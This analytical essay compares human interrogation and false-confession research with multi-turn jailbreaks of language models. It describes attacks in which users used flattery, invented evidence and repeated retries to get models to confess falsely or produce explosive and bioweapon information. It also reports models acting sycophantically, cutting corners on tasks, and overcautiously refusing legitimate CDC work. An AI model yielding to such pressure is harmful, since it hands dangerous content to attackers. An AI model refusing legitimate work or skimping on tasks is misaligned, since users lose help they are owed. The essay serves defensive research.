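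Kassin and colleagues review several other personal risk factors. Adolescents give more weight to immediate rewards, such as going home, and are overrepresented among proven false confessors. People with intellectual disabilities may not understand their rights or the consequences of an answer. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, autism, prenatal exposure to alcohol, mental illness and past trauma can also increase the risk, in different ways. Of 34 British wrongful convictions that rested mainly on confessions, 24 primarily involved a suspect's mental vulnerabilities.

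Innocence can put suspects at risk. In an experiment with a mock crime, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

### False evidence in the laboratory

American courts allow police to lie to suspects about evidence. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of such lies in 1996. The experimenter warned students typing letters on a computer not to touch one key because it would crash the machine. The computer then crashed, although nobody had touched the key, and the experimenter asked each student to sign a confession. Without false evidence, 48% signed. When someone posing as another participant claimed to have seen the student press the key, 94% signed, and some came to believe they had pressed it.

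In the meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.88 compared with direct questioning and by 4.34 compared with information-gathering interviews.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. In one, researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, and a false witness supported the accusation against some of them. None of the students confessed. People can easily press a key without noticing, but most know whether they have broken a lamp, so false evidence may work best when someone cannot rule out the accusation from memory.

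But strong enough evidence can overcome a clearer memory. In 2009, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade showed participants video edited to make them appear to steal money during a gambling task. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had done it. Innocent people may also confess because they trust the real evidence to clear them. In experiments by Jennifer Perillo and Kassin, innocent students were more likely to confess to cheating when the experimenter said a camera had recorded the session, without saying what the recording showed.

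### The Campbell review

The two types of questioning affect innocent people differently. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2012) conducted a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They analyzed 12 sets of experiments with 1,814 participants and, separately, five field studies covering 608 real interrogations.

They reported each effect as a standardized difference, g, which they calculated from the odds ratio (OR) approximately as

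g = ln(OR) / 1.65

The table gives the experiments' results as approximate odds ratios, with g in parentheses. An odds ratio above 1 means the first method in a comparison produced more confessions than the second.

| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against direct questioning | 2.1 (0.46) | 3.4 (0.74) |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | 3.0 (0.67) | 0.7 (−0.23, not significant) |
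| Information-gathering against accusatorial | 2.9 (0.64) | 0.3 (−0.77) |

Accusatorial methods produced more confessions from both guilty and innocent participants. If 10% of innocent people confessed under direct questioning, an odds ratio of 3.4 would raise that to about 27%. Information-gathering methods produced more true confessions without a significant change in false ones.

The evidence on information-gathering is limited. The comparison with direct questioning included 110 participants for each outcome, and the comparison with accusatorial methods included 215. Meissner also helped run all of those experiments. The review calls its findings preliminary.

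In the field studies, accusatorial and information-gathering methods were both associated with more confessions, with nearly equal effects (g = 0.90 and 0.86). Researchers could not tell which of those confessions were true.

### ChatGPT accepts an accusation

In 2026, The Intercept described an attempt to get a false confession from a language model. Paul Heaton, the academic director of a criminal justice center at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, accused ChatGPT of hacking into his email and texting his contacts. ChatGPT could not have done either.

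Heaton used tactics from the Reid technique. He first tried bargaining and threats, telling the model that things would go better if it admitted what it had done. ChatGPT kept denying the accusation. He then claimed, using a real person's name, that an OpenAI employee had told him about a design flaw that let ChatGPT into his email. By his account, the model still indicated that the accusation was impossible, but that it could not prove his claims were false.

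Heaton then drafted a confession and revised it until ChatGPT would endorse it. The final text says OpenAI's investigation found that a system linked to the session sent the messages. It adds "I accept this conclusion" and offers to help prevent a recurrence.

This is a weak confession because the statement attributes the act to an OpenAI system and the finding to OpenAI, and the model never describes doing anything itself. If OpenAI had really investigated, accepting its result might have been reasonable. Repeated drafting also helped Heaton get the confession, because he could keep softening the text until the model accepted it. Police may do the same with a suspect, but the signature then shows only that the suspect found one version acceptable.

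The exercise was also a single conversation, and Heaton ran no comparison that left out the threats or the false evidence. The article does not give the number of drafts the model rejected. Its writer discloses a fellowship at Heaton's center.

Kassin told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks the stress, fatigue and sleep deprivation that make people vulnerable, and asked who could be safe if even a chatbot can be induced to confess. But a model also lacks some of the protection people have. An innocent suspect usually remembers where he was, while ChatGPT could draw on a general understanding of what it can do but had no record of its activity outside the conversation to check Heaton's story against. In that respect it was more like the students at the keyboard than the ones accused of breaking a lamp.

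The distinction between compliant and internalized confessions is harder to apply to a language model. With a person, researchers can ask again after the pressure ends. In a new conversation, ChatGPT would have no access to the false evidence and would presumably deny sending the messages, but that would be little evidence of what it would have maintained in the old one. A better test would be for someone else to ask neutrally, in the same conversation, who sent the messages. If the model still accepted responsibility, the false evidence would have affected more than its willingness to sign a confession.

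### When a user keeps objecting

Most users who press a model just tell it that it is wrong, without inventing evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models stick to answers they can see are their own, but lose too much confidence when someone contradicts them. Refusals can also weaken, as they did in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* when a simulated user persisted.

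Giving up a correct answer is a different mistake from giving up a refusal. A user who disputes a date may know the right one, so the objection is some evidence that the model is wrong, whereas disputing a refusal shows only that the user still wants the content. Repeating the same objection adds almost no evidence in either case, so a model that holds firm the first time and gives way the fifth has probably responded to something else.

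Gudjonsson's test could be adapted to measure this. Researchers would ask a model misleading questions to get a yield score, then tell it that its answers were wrong, without giving a reason, to get a shift score. They would need to include wrong first answers as well as right ones, because a model should correct its mistakes after criticism, and one that never shifts would do badly with users who are right.

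Repeating the objection would show whether the pressure builds. For each objection t, researchers would calculate

h_t = answers abandoned after objection t / answers still standing before it

Suppose each objection makes the model abandon 10% of the answers it has kept so far, so that h_t is always 10%. After five objections, it would have abandoned about 41% of its answers, even though the fifth objection was no more effective than the first. The cumulative total can therefore rise without the pressure building. Building pressure would tend to raise h_t, but the model will usually abandon its least firmly held answers first, which lowers h_t. To separate these effects, researchers could compare the fifth objection with a first objection that follows four neutral messages.

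### Tests by two security companies

Cisco and Mindgard have published alarming results about persistence. Both sell AI security products or services, so they have a reason to publicize failures, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (The Next Web, July 2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The researchers gradually steered the conversation around the models' restrictions. The article does not say how many attempts this took or how useful the information would have been.

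The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, but these are almost certainly not rates for biological weapons. They match the range in Conley and Chang's study from May, which also covered 15 models from the same five companies but included many kinds of harmful request, such as hate speech and profanity. The article therefore gives no specific success rate for the claim about five turns.

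One of the five attack strategies in the May study was to reframe a request after the model refused, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. This kind of persistence worked much better against some models than others. For every strategy, success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

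A model's settings can also greatly affect how well it resists repeated pressure. Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn success rate by almost 45 points, though one model is not enough to show that reasoning generally helps.

Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. That fits the May study, in which about 8% of attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model. But making models refuse more firmly can also hinder scientists who keep objecting to a refusal and may be right. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a hantavirus outbreak.

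Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a conversation of about 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The tester flattered the model and repeatedly made the false claim that some of its replies had not appeared on the screen. The model eventually gave instructions for making an explosive, along with other harmful content.

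The false claims worked much like false evidence. Claude could not see the user's screen, and in its reasoning it began to consider that a hidden filter might be removing its words. It called the episode "a good example of the limits of my self-knowledge." Reilly similarly came to distrust his memory, although Claude was right that it could not tell what the user saw. Its mistake was to believe the user and then treat the supposed filter as a reason to produce more.

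Mindgard attributes the result to the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values. The document says that Claude deserves respectful treatment, and Mindgard argues that this primes the model to respond to flattery. The test provides little support for that claim, because it was a single conversation with no version that left out the praise. Mindgard also reports that Grok volunteered dangerous content after an earlier attack, and Anthropic's document cannot explain how another company's model behaves. In the comparison by Meincke and colleagues, praise alone had only a small effect.

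The tester says that no message directly requested anything illegal. But the tester twice chose an option mentioning malicious code and weapons from a list Claude had proposed, which comes close to a request. By the end, the conversation history also contained several milder harmful replies that could have served as precedents. The praise, false claims and precedents built up together, so there is no way to tell which mattered most.

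Conversation length matters when developers test their models. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Sonnet 4.5 failed less than 5% of the time in most risk areas, whereas its predecessor had failed 20% to 40% of the time in many of them. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that 15 turns, the length used in those tests, was too short. Mindgard's 25-turn conversation illustrates the concern, though one success doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

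### What could take the place of exhaustion

A model cannot get tired or want to go home. The closest thing to fatigue that researchers have reported involves the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. According to Fortune (2025), the AI company Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 hurried, cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of room, even if it had plenty left. Cognition fixed this by enabling a much larger limit and using only part of it. The shortcuts therefore depended on the model's often mistaken estimate of the remaining space, not on how much work it had done. This finding doesn't suggest that a model short of room becomes more willing to grant harmful requests.

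Training to please users is a more likely reason for giving way. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model may therefore have learned that when a user keeps objecting, agreeing or partly conceding usually gets a better rating than refusing a third time. This tendency, called sycophancy, would produce something like a high shift score without any anxiety. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says that safety training substantially reduced sycophancy in Sonnet 4.5. If sycophancy helped Mindgard's attack, the training had not removed enough of it.

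The other likely reason is that a model often cannot check what users tell it. Heaton's exercise fits this explanation better. If a tendency to please users had been enough, insisting on a confession should have worked, but ChatGPT confessed only after he added a claim it could not disprove. This is uncertain, because by then the model had also faced further rounds of pressure, which could also explain the confession.

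Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by running a version of Heaton's exercise in which the model can check a reliable record of the messages it sent. A model that yielded only because it lacked information should no longer yield, while one trained to please might still look for wording that both sides could accept.

Developers could also make some of these claims easy to check. The software that runs a chat normally records which replies it has delivered, so it could signal to the model whether the last one reached the user. This check is unnecessary for dangerous content, because instructions for making an explosive are no safer to write when a user says the previous set never appeared.

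## How much attack success comes from persuasion and how much from retries

A multi-turn attack may succeed mainly because it includes many tries. A request that fails nineteen times may succeed on the twentieth by chance, even if nothing in the conversation made the model more willing. Experiments on people usually avoid this problem. In Freedman and Fraser's study, each homeowner heard the billboard request once, so extra tries cannot explain why those first asked to display a small sign agreed more often.

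If retries account for most attack success, defenders would gain more from limiting the number of attempts than from recognizing flattery or escalation.

### The retry formula

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

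P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model refuses 95% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of five tries would lower that chance to 23%.

Some attacks rely almost entirely on retries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that sends many randomly altered versions of one request until a version works. The paper reports no significant pattern linking the successful alterations to the content of the requests.

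The formula overestimates success when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but after 20 tries only 44% of the requests will have succeeded, not the 64% the formula gives. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some real requests succeeded on nearly every try, while many never succeeded in 100 tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the formula fits each individual request, but that the average success rate over many requests approaches 100% more slowly.

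*AutoAdv* (2025) reported that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time in one, and credited the improvement to gradual steering. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed up to 88% of the time, so retries could explain all of the improvement. But they would reach 88% only if every request were equally likely to succeed, and would fall well short of 86% if some requests were much harder than others. The two percentages alone can't show how much of the improvement came from steering rather than retries.

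Tries within one conversation are not independent either. An attacker can use each reply to improve the next message, which raises the chance that later tries succeed, but a refusal that stays in the conversation history can lower it. Jordan cites a 2025 study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal, although those conversations may also have involved harder requests.

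### The same request, fifty times

The simplest way to measure the effect of retries is to repeat a request unchanged. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using 160 requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request to Llama 2 (7B) 50 times, in a new conversation each time, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the earlier evaluation, a single try had succeeded for 31% of the requests. Most of the jailbreak methods had stayed below 60% on this model. Repeating the request therefore did about as well as the best of them, which had reached 88% under a different judge.

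That result probably overstates how well retries would work against a current product. Llama 2 is an old model, and the researchers set its randomness very high. Many of the requests were also barely harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has little reason to refuse.

Chouldechova and colleagues also explain why randomness helps an attacker who can retry. In a test on 100 other requests, more randomness hardly changed the average chance of success on one try, except at the highest settings. But it raised some requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, and many of these succeeded after repeated tries.

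Unequal numbers of tries can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% figure came from sampling 392 replies per request, and the 31% figure from sampling one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

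### Five attacks under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to remove such differences. They ran five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using the same 159 harmful requests. Three of the attacks were Crescendo, the Foot-In-The-Door attack and Chain of Attack, a 2024 method distinct from the interrogation-themed one of the same name. The other two, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, can drop a failing approach and start another.

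Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then ran all five under the same budget of at most 10 exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. They scored the results twice, first using the judge that normally comes with each attack, and then counting a success only if three different judges agreed.

The table shows the success rates averaged over the four target models, in percent.

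| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Tight budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 89 | 68 | 39 | 33 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86 | 81 | 20 | 19 |
| X-Teaming | 78 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
| Crescendo | 58 | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| ActorBreaker | 53 | 24 | 34 | 17 |

Under equal conditions, Crescendo rose from fourth place to first, and Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door lost their lead. Crescendo did best against three of the models, but X-Teaming did best against GPT-5, succeeding on 25% of the requests. Chain of Attack had appeared to succeed on 81% of them with its original budget and judge.

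Retries explain some of these changes. Under the tight budget, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half and X-Teaming's by nearly a third, while Crescendo's did not fall. Foot-In-The-Door hardly depended on its budget, but its success rate fell from 86% to 20% when all three judges had to agree. Most of its apparent success therefore came from a lenient judge rather than from persuasion or retries. The 94% that Weng and colleagues reported for this attack in 2025 may partly reflect the same leniency. Requiring three judges to agree probably also rejects some real successes, so the strict figures may be somewhat low.

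Zhang and colleagues then replaced parts of Crescendo, one at a time, with the matching parts of the other attacks. Changing how the attack writes its messages lowered success substantially. Changing how it rewords a failed message or decides when to retry or start over made less difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may have done better because they write each message after reading the model's latest reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance.

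If so, a good attacker has an advantage over blind retries. The test still doesn't isolate persuasion, because writing a message involves choosing its topic, wording and pace as well as any influence technique. Starting from Crescendo may also have favored its way of writing messages, since the borrowed parts weren't designed to fit the rest of the attack.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues favors retries as the explanation for attack success. Crescendo follows one general plan, with only random variation between runs, while X-Teaming works through a list of different plans. When the researchers ran each approach repeatedly and kept the other parts the same, both ended at about the same success rate, but Crescendo reached it sooner.

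### What the earlier turns add

Retries don't explain all of the attacks' success. If they did, deleting the earlier turns of a conversation would make no difference, but Kumarappan and Mujoo found that it made a large difference for some models and requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tested an attack that gives the model a role and builds on its replies. The full attack succeeded on 94% of 100 requests against a small Llama 3 model. When they removed the history, so that each message was sent separately, the success rate fell by about 25 percentage points. No other change they tested had a larger effect.

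Even so, the separate messages must have succeeded on roughly 70% of the requests, so most of this attack's success did not need a conversation. The 70% does not measure plain retries, because the messages contained the invented role and softened wording.

The researchers also kept the final message fixed and changed the earlier turns. Compliance fell when they shuffled those turns, cut some of them or inserted a refusal. Retries cannot explain this, because the final message was the same each time. Measurements inside models also suggest that earlier turns have an effect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that, after a full Crescendo conversation, a model represented its own harmful reply more like a harmless one. When the model received only the final message, the representation was clearly different.

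A successful attack may contain more messages than it needs. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed only the attacker's last few messages from successful attacks in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies, to find the shortest ending that reached the original level of success. In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the attacker needed about half of the messages on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

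Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the earlier turns to discover the later messages, even if the model did not need to see them. Retries may also have made the earlier turns look less necessary than they were, because each shorter version the researchers ran gave the model another chance to comply, and they recorded the shortest one that worked. Running each version many times would show whether it worked reliably or only by chance.

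Other comparisons suggest that spreading an attack over several messages is often unnecessary. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker to manipulate an AI agent, once with a single message and once with up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the best success rates were 73.1% and 77.4%, respectively. Ha, Kim and colleagues, in *One-Shot is Enough*, rewrote whole jailbreak conversations as single messages. This removes the back-and-forth but keeps the persuasion, since a single message can still include everything the attacker said.

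### Four attackers and nine targets

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine other models. They gave each attacker general instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, and let it run a ten-turn conversation on its own. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

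The main result is that attacks succeeded on 97.14% of the requests, or all but two. A request counts as a success if any of its 36 conversations, one for each pairing of attacker and target, produced a reply with the top score. Success rates for individual targets varied widely. They were 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 2.86%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet.

As a control, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of top scores, at 4.28%. Retries could explain much of the gap between 4.28% and 90%, because DeepSeek-V3 gave up to 40 replies per request across the four attackers. If all the requests were equally difficult, 40 independent tries at 4.28% would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The requests probably varied in difficulty, so retries alone would have done worse than that. A control with 40 direct tries per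 request would have been more informative.

The differences between the attackers' success rates are better evidence that what they say matters, not just how many turns they get. Every attacker had the same requests, targets and number of turns, but DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

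In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with newer models. The attacking models had five turns to get another model to write an essay arguing against the scientific or historical consensus on one of six topics. Against Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 got the essay in 30% of conversations, Qwen3.5 in 58% and a second copy of Opus in 65%. Some attackers declined to argue for the most offensive claims, so they made fewer real attempts. Success also varied widely by topic, and the second copy of Opus got all ten essays on creationism but none denying the Holocaust.

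Hagendorff and colleagues recorded flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research framing in 68.56% and a hypothetical framing in 65.67%. The attackers mostly used techniques that their instructions had named, so these shares reflect the instructions more than what attackers discover for themselves. The researchers also never removed a technique to see whether success fell, so their results don't identify which techniques work.

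### Forty named tactics

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker a list of 40 persuasion tactics from social psychology. Before each message, the attacker had to analyze the target's last reply and choose a tactic. The researchers trained the attacker to succeed in as few turns as possible, and it averaged a success rate of 87.3% against four small models.

The best competing attacker, which had no list of persuasion tactics, reached 86.2%. The difference of about one point is weak evidence that having such a list helps. The trained attacker also never used 13 of its 40 tactics, including reciprocity and supply scarcity, two standard principles in research on human persuasion.

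Feng and colleagues attribute their results to the psychological design, based on experiments in which they removed parts of the training. Success against one target fell from 93.0% to 66.5% without the initial training on example conversations, and to 87.7% without the rule that denied credit unless every turn included an analysis in the required format. These experiments show that the training method mattered, but they didn't test whether the choice of tactic did, because the researchers never removed a tactic or assigned one at random.

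Feng and colleagues recorded how often each tactic worked. Against one model, logical appeals succeeded 53% of the time and appeals to shared values 2%. But the attacker chose when to use each tactic, so a tactic it saved for later turns would have been used on requests where another tactic had already failed. For that reason, Feng and colleagues call these data observational.

The results are also a poor guide to persuasion over many turns, because the median successful attack against every target needed only one message. Against the Llama model, 67% of requests succeeded on the first turn, 78% by the second and 80% by the third. If every request had an independent 67% chance of success on each turn, 89% would have succeeded by the second turn and 96% by the third. Success probably leveled off because the remaining requests were harder.

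### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use the same final request in every condition and change only what comes before it. Meincke and colleagues came close with matched controls, but most of their comparisons involved wording within a single message. Jordan's design is better suited to conversations. Besides the harmless question and the refused larger request, it includes a refused request on an unrelated topic, to test whether any refusal would have the same effect.

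A test needs to compare a technique with both the request made alone and the request preceded by a harmless question, because the choice of control can change the conclusion. In Jordan's experiment, asking the harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by almost 18 points on average. A technique would therefore look more effective than it is if that were the only control. But because any earlier turn tends to lower compliance, a useful technique could look ineffective if compared only with the request made alone.

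Every condition should also get the same number of replies from the target, including replies that the attacker discards. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly matched this number when comparing single-message and multi-turn attacks. Reported message counts can omit much of the search. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.46 messages per attack, but counts only the messages on the chosen path. Its method could explore up to 24 paths of up to four turns each, or 96 messages in total.

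The researchers would then replace one technique at a time with neutral text of similar length. Chen and colleagues did something similar with whole families of techniques, and found that making a request concrete mattered most and that some appeals to legitimacy backfired. Feng and colleagues propose testing individual tactics by assigning them at random at matching points in a conversation and having a separate model write the messages. That would keep the results from being distorted by which tactics the attacker prefers or how well it uses a particular one.

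The judges should not know which condition a reply came from, and the results should include success for each request as well as the average. Adding new requests would usually improve the estimate's precision more than repeating the same ones would, because a technique's effect varies so much between requests.

Removing techniques one at a time could still miss some that work only in combination or that an attacker can easily replace with others. The test should therefore include a condition with none of the techniques, in which the attacker has the same number of tries but can only repeat the request in neutral words. The success rate in that condition would measure the effect of retries, and persuasion could explain any additional success in the full attack.

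## How people resist interrogation, and what models can be trained to do

Limiting an attacker's retries does not protect a model that complies on the first try. People who expect persuasive questioning can learn the tactics, practice resisting them, follow a fixed rule such as staying silent, or rely on protections that someone else enforces. Each of these defenses has a rough counterpart in language models. Practice looks especially promising because a developer can train a model against thousands of attacks. However, any of these defenses can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

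### Knowing the tactics

In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies* (2020), Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues tested whether advance warning helps people resist the Scharff technique, in which a friendly interviewer seems to know nearly everything already. They advised half of 120 sources to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. An interviewer then used either the Scharff technique or ordinary open and direct questions.

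The advice made almost no difference. Sources who received it gave an average of 1.62 pieces of information that the interviewer already had, compared with 1.65 for the others. The advised sources did try more ways of resisting when they faced the Scharff technique, so they had absorbed the advice but could not make it work.

The sources probably failed because the strategy depends on knowing what the interviewer knows. The Scharff technique hides this, and a warning about a tactic does not reveal it. The sources had also only heard about the strategy, not practiced it, and Rantamäki and colleagues recommend testing more thorough training.

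A model can also recognize a tactic without resisting it. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the models' reasoning sometimes described the user's flattery, yet praise still raised compliance by seven percentage points. Recognition may have helped in the conversations where it occurred, and comparing those with the rest would show whether it did. But its value is limited, because a student who thanks the model before asking a chemistry question is also flattering it, and the model can't tell from the flattery whether the answer is dangerous.

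A general warning can make a model resist more attacks, but it can also make the model less helpful with harmless requests. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses on a small Llama 3.1 model, using seven multi-turn attacks. One defense, Self-Reminder, tells the model in the prompt to respond responsibly. It lowered the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 44.0%. The share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model fully answered also fell, from 93.0% to 61.1%. The reminder seems to have made the model more cautious in general, without making it much better at telling attackers from honest users.

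### Practice against weakened arguments

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to a virus after a vaccine. He chose beliefs that people rarely hear disputed, such as that they should brush their teeth after every meal. He and Demetrios Papageorgis gave some students arguments for these beliefs and gave others weak arguments against them, along with refutations. Later, the students read a strong attack on each belief.

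On a 15-point scale, students' average agreement was about 12.6 without any attack. After an attack, it was 6.6 for students with no preparation, 7.4 for those who had read supporting arguments, and 10.3 for those who had seen weak objections refuted. Seeing weak objections refuted therefore helped much more than reading supporting arguments.

Later research supports the basic effect. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 comparisons and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion better than unprepared people by 0.43 standard deviations. Inoculation worked about as well against new arguments as against those the treatment had covered. The protection seemed to weaken after about two weeks. This is not a problem for a trained model, because its training stays in place until someone changes it.

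Inoculation can also make people suspicious of true claims as well as false ones. Researchers have built games that teach players to recognize the tricks used in fake news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed several experiments with such games and found that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling false headlines from true ones. A larger analysis led by Almog Simchon in 2025 found that inoculation did help people tell true from false, without making them more suspicious overall. The disagreement matters for models because a defense that only increases suspicion will make them refuse more legitimate requests.

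People also need a reason to think the lesson applies to them. In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to spot advertisements that relied on authorities with no relevant expertise. The students resisted these advertisements best after discovering that one had just fooled them. Telling them they were vulnerable helped much less. Most people think advertising influences others more than themselves, so they may assume a lesson about manipulation is meant for other people.

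The evidence for inoculation is good, but it mostly concerns attitudes to health, politics and products. A suspect under questioning is weighing consequences more than defending a belief, so it is unclear how much inoculation would help. The suspect would also have to recognize the tactic while it was happening.

### Training a model on multi-turn attacks

The closest counterpart in models is to train them on conversations in which an attacker tries to mislead them. Miah and colleagues did this in eight steps:

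1. They took 300 harmful requests from public benchmarks and set 120 aside for the final test.
2. They ran five automated attack methods, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, against several models and collected 4,000 conversations.
3. They cut each conversation into examples, one ending at each user message, so that the model would practice deciding early as well as late.
4. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each example. It listed any of 11 manipulation cues, rated how plausible an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent were, and gave a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determined whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline.
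5. Where the label was to decline, they replaced the original reply with a refusal.
6. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that moved gradually toward a sensitive but acceptable question.
7. They trained the small Llama model to write these labels itself before each reply.
8. They had the model produce eight replies to each example and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make the better ones more likely.

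In the last step, the training compares each reply with the other seven:

A_i = Σ_k w_k (R_k,i − mean R_k)

A_i is the credit that reply i receives, R_k,i is its reward on measure k, and w_k is the weight of that measure. The measures are the accuracy of the risk score (weight 0.3), the accuracy of the cues (0.2) and whether the reply and chosen action fit the situation (0.5). The penalty for underestimating the risk by one point is twice the penalty for overestimating it by one point. But refusing a harmless request earns the lowest possible reward for the reply itself, which discourages the model from refusing everything to be safe.

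Part of this design comes from research on people. The cues draw on Cialdini's principles of persuasion and on Freedman and Fraser's work on small requests. The two readings of the user's intent follow a method that Richards Heuer described for intelligence analysts, who compare competing explanations to avoid settling on one too early.

The table gives the average results that Miah and colleagues report, in percent. The harmless requests all concern topics that sound risky.

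| Defense | Type | Attack success rate | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Self-Reminder | Added instruction | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Separate filter | 55.1 | 90.3 |
| NBF | Separate filter | 50.6 | 87.5 |
| X-Guard | Multi-turn training | 44.4 | 87.5 |
| Red Queen Guard | Multi-turn training | 37.5 | 78.8 |
| STAIR | Training to reason about safety | 31.4 | 53.1 |
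| TRACE, first stage only | Multi-turn training with reasoning | 29.0 | 90.1 |
| TRACE, both stages | Multi-turn training with reasoning | 14.5 | 93.3 |

On these figures, TRACE reduced attack success by about 60 percentage points with no measurable increase in wrong refusals. The same training worked about as well on a Qwen model, where attack success fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. STAIR was the next best at stopping attacks but failed to fully answer nearly half of the harmless requests.

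The comparison favors TRACE, though, because five of the seven test attacks also appeared in its training. Those five succeeded an average of 12.5% of the time against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR. The two attacks that were new to TRACE averaged 19.6% and 22.1%, a difference of about three requests out of 120. Apart from its resistance to familiar attacks, TRACE's main advantage over STAIR was therefore that it refused far fewer harmless requests.

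The measure of wrong refusals is also incomplete, because both tests of harmless requests use single messages, while the defense is meant for conversations. The model might still mistake an honest user for an attacker if the user spends eight messages moving from the history of poisons to how a detective would identify one. The 600 sensitive conversations in the training data should help with such cases, but testing this directly would require similar conversations that the model had not seen.

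How much the named cues contribute is also unclear. During attacks, the trained model flagged a cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but it flagged almost none in ordinary conversations. Several of the attack methods stop once they succeed, which affects which attacks reach a seventh turn and probably explains some of the rise. Training a version without the cues would show whether naming them helps or whether the model mainly benefits from seeing thousands of labeled attacks. Either way, the training links a cue to a decision about what to do next, whereas the models in Meincke's experiment only remarked on the tactic.

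Training lowered the chance that each attempt would succeed but did not eliminate it, so retries still work against a trained model. Miah and colleagues also tested a single-message attack that could make repeated attempts. It succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 11.7% within three attempts would imply about 34% within ten, so the extra attempts explain most of the increase.

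Other studies have found smaller improvements. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested the open model OLMoE against X-Teaming, an attacker that adapts during the conversation. The original model had a harmlessness score of 0. Safety training on single messages raised the score to 0.20, and a version that took the whole conversation into account raised it to between 0.45 and 0.55. The rate of wrong refusals rose only from 0.17 to 0.19. Even with the better training, the model still often complied with the attacker.

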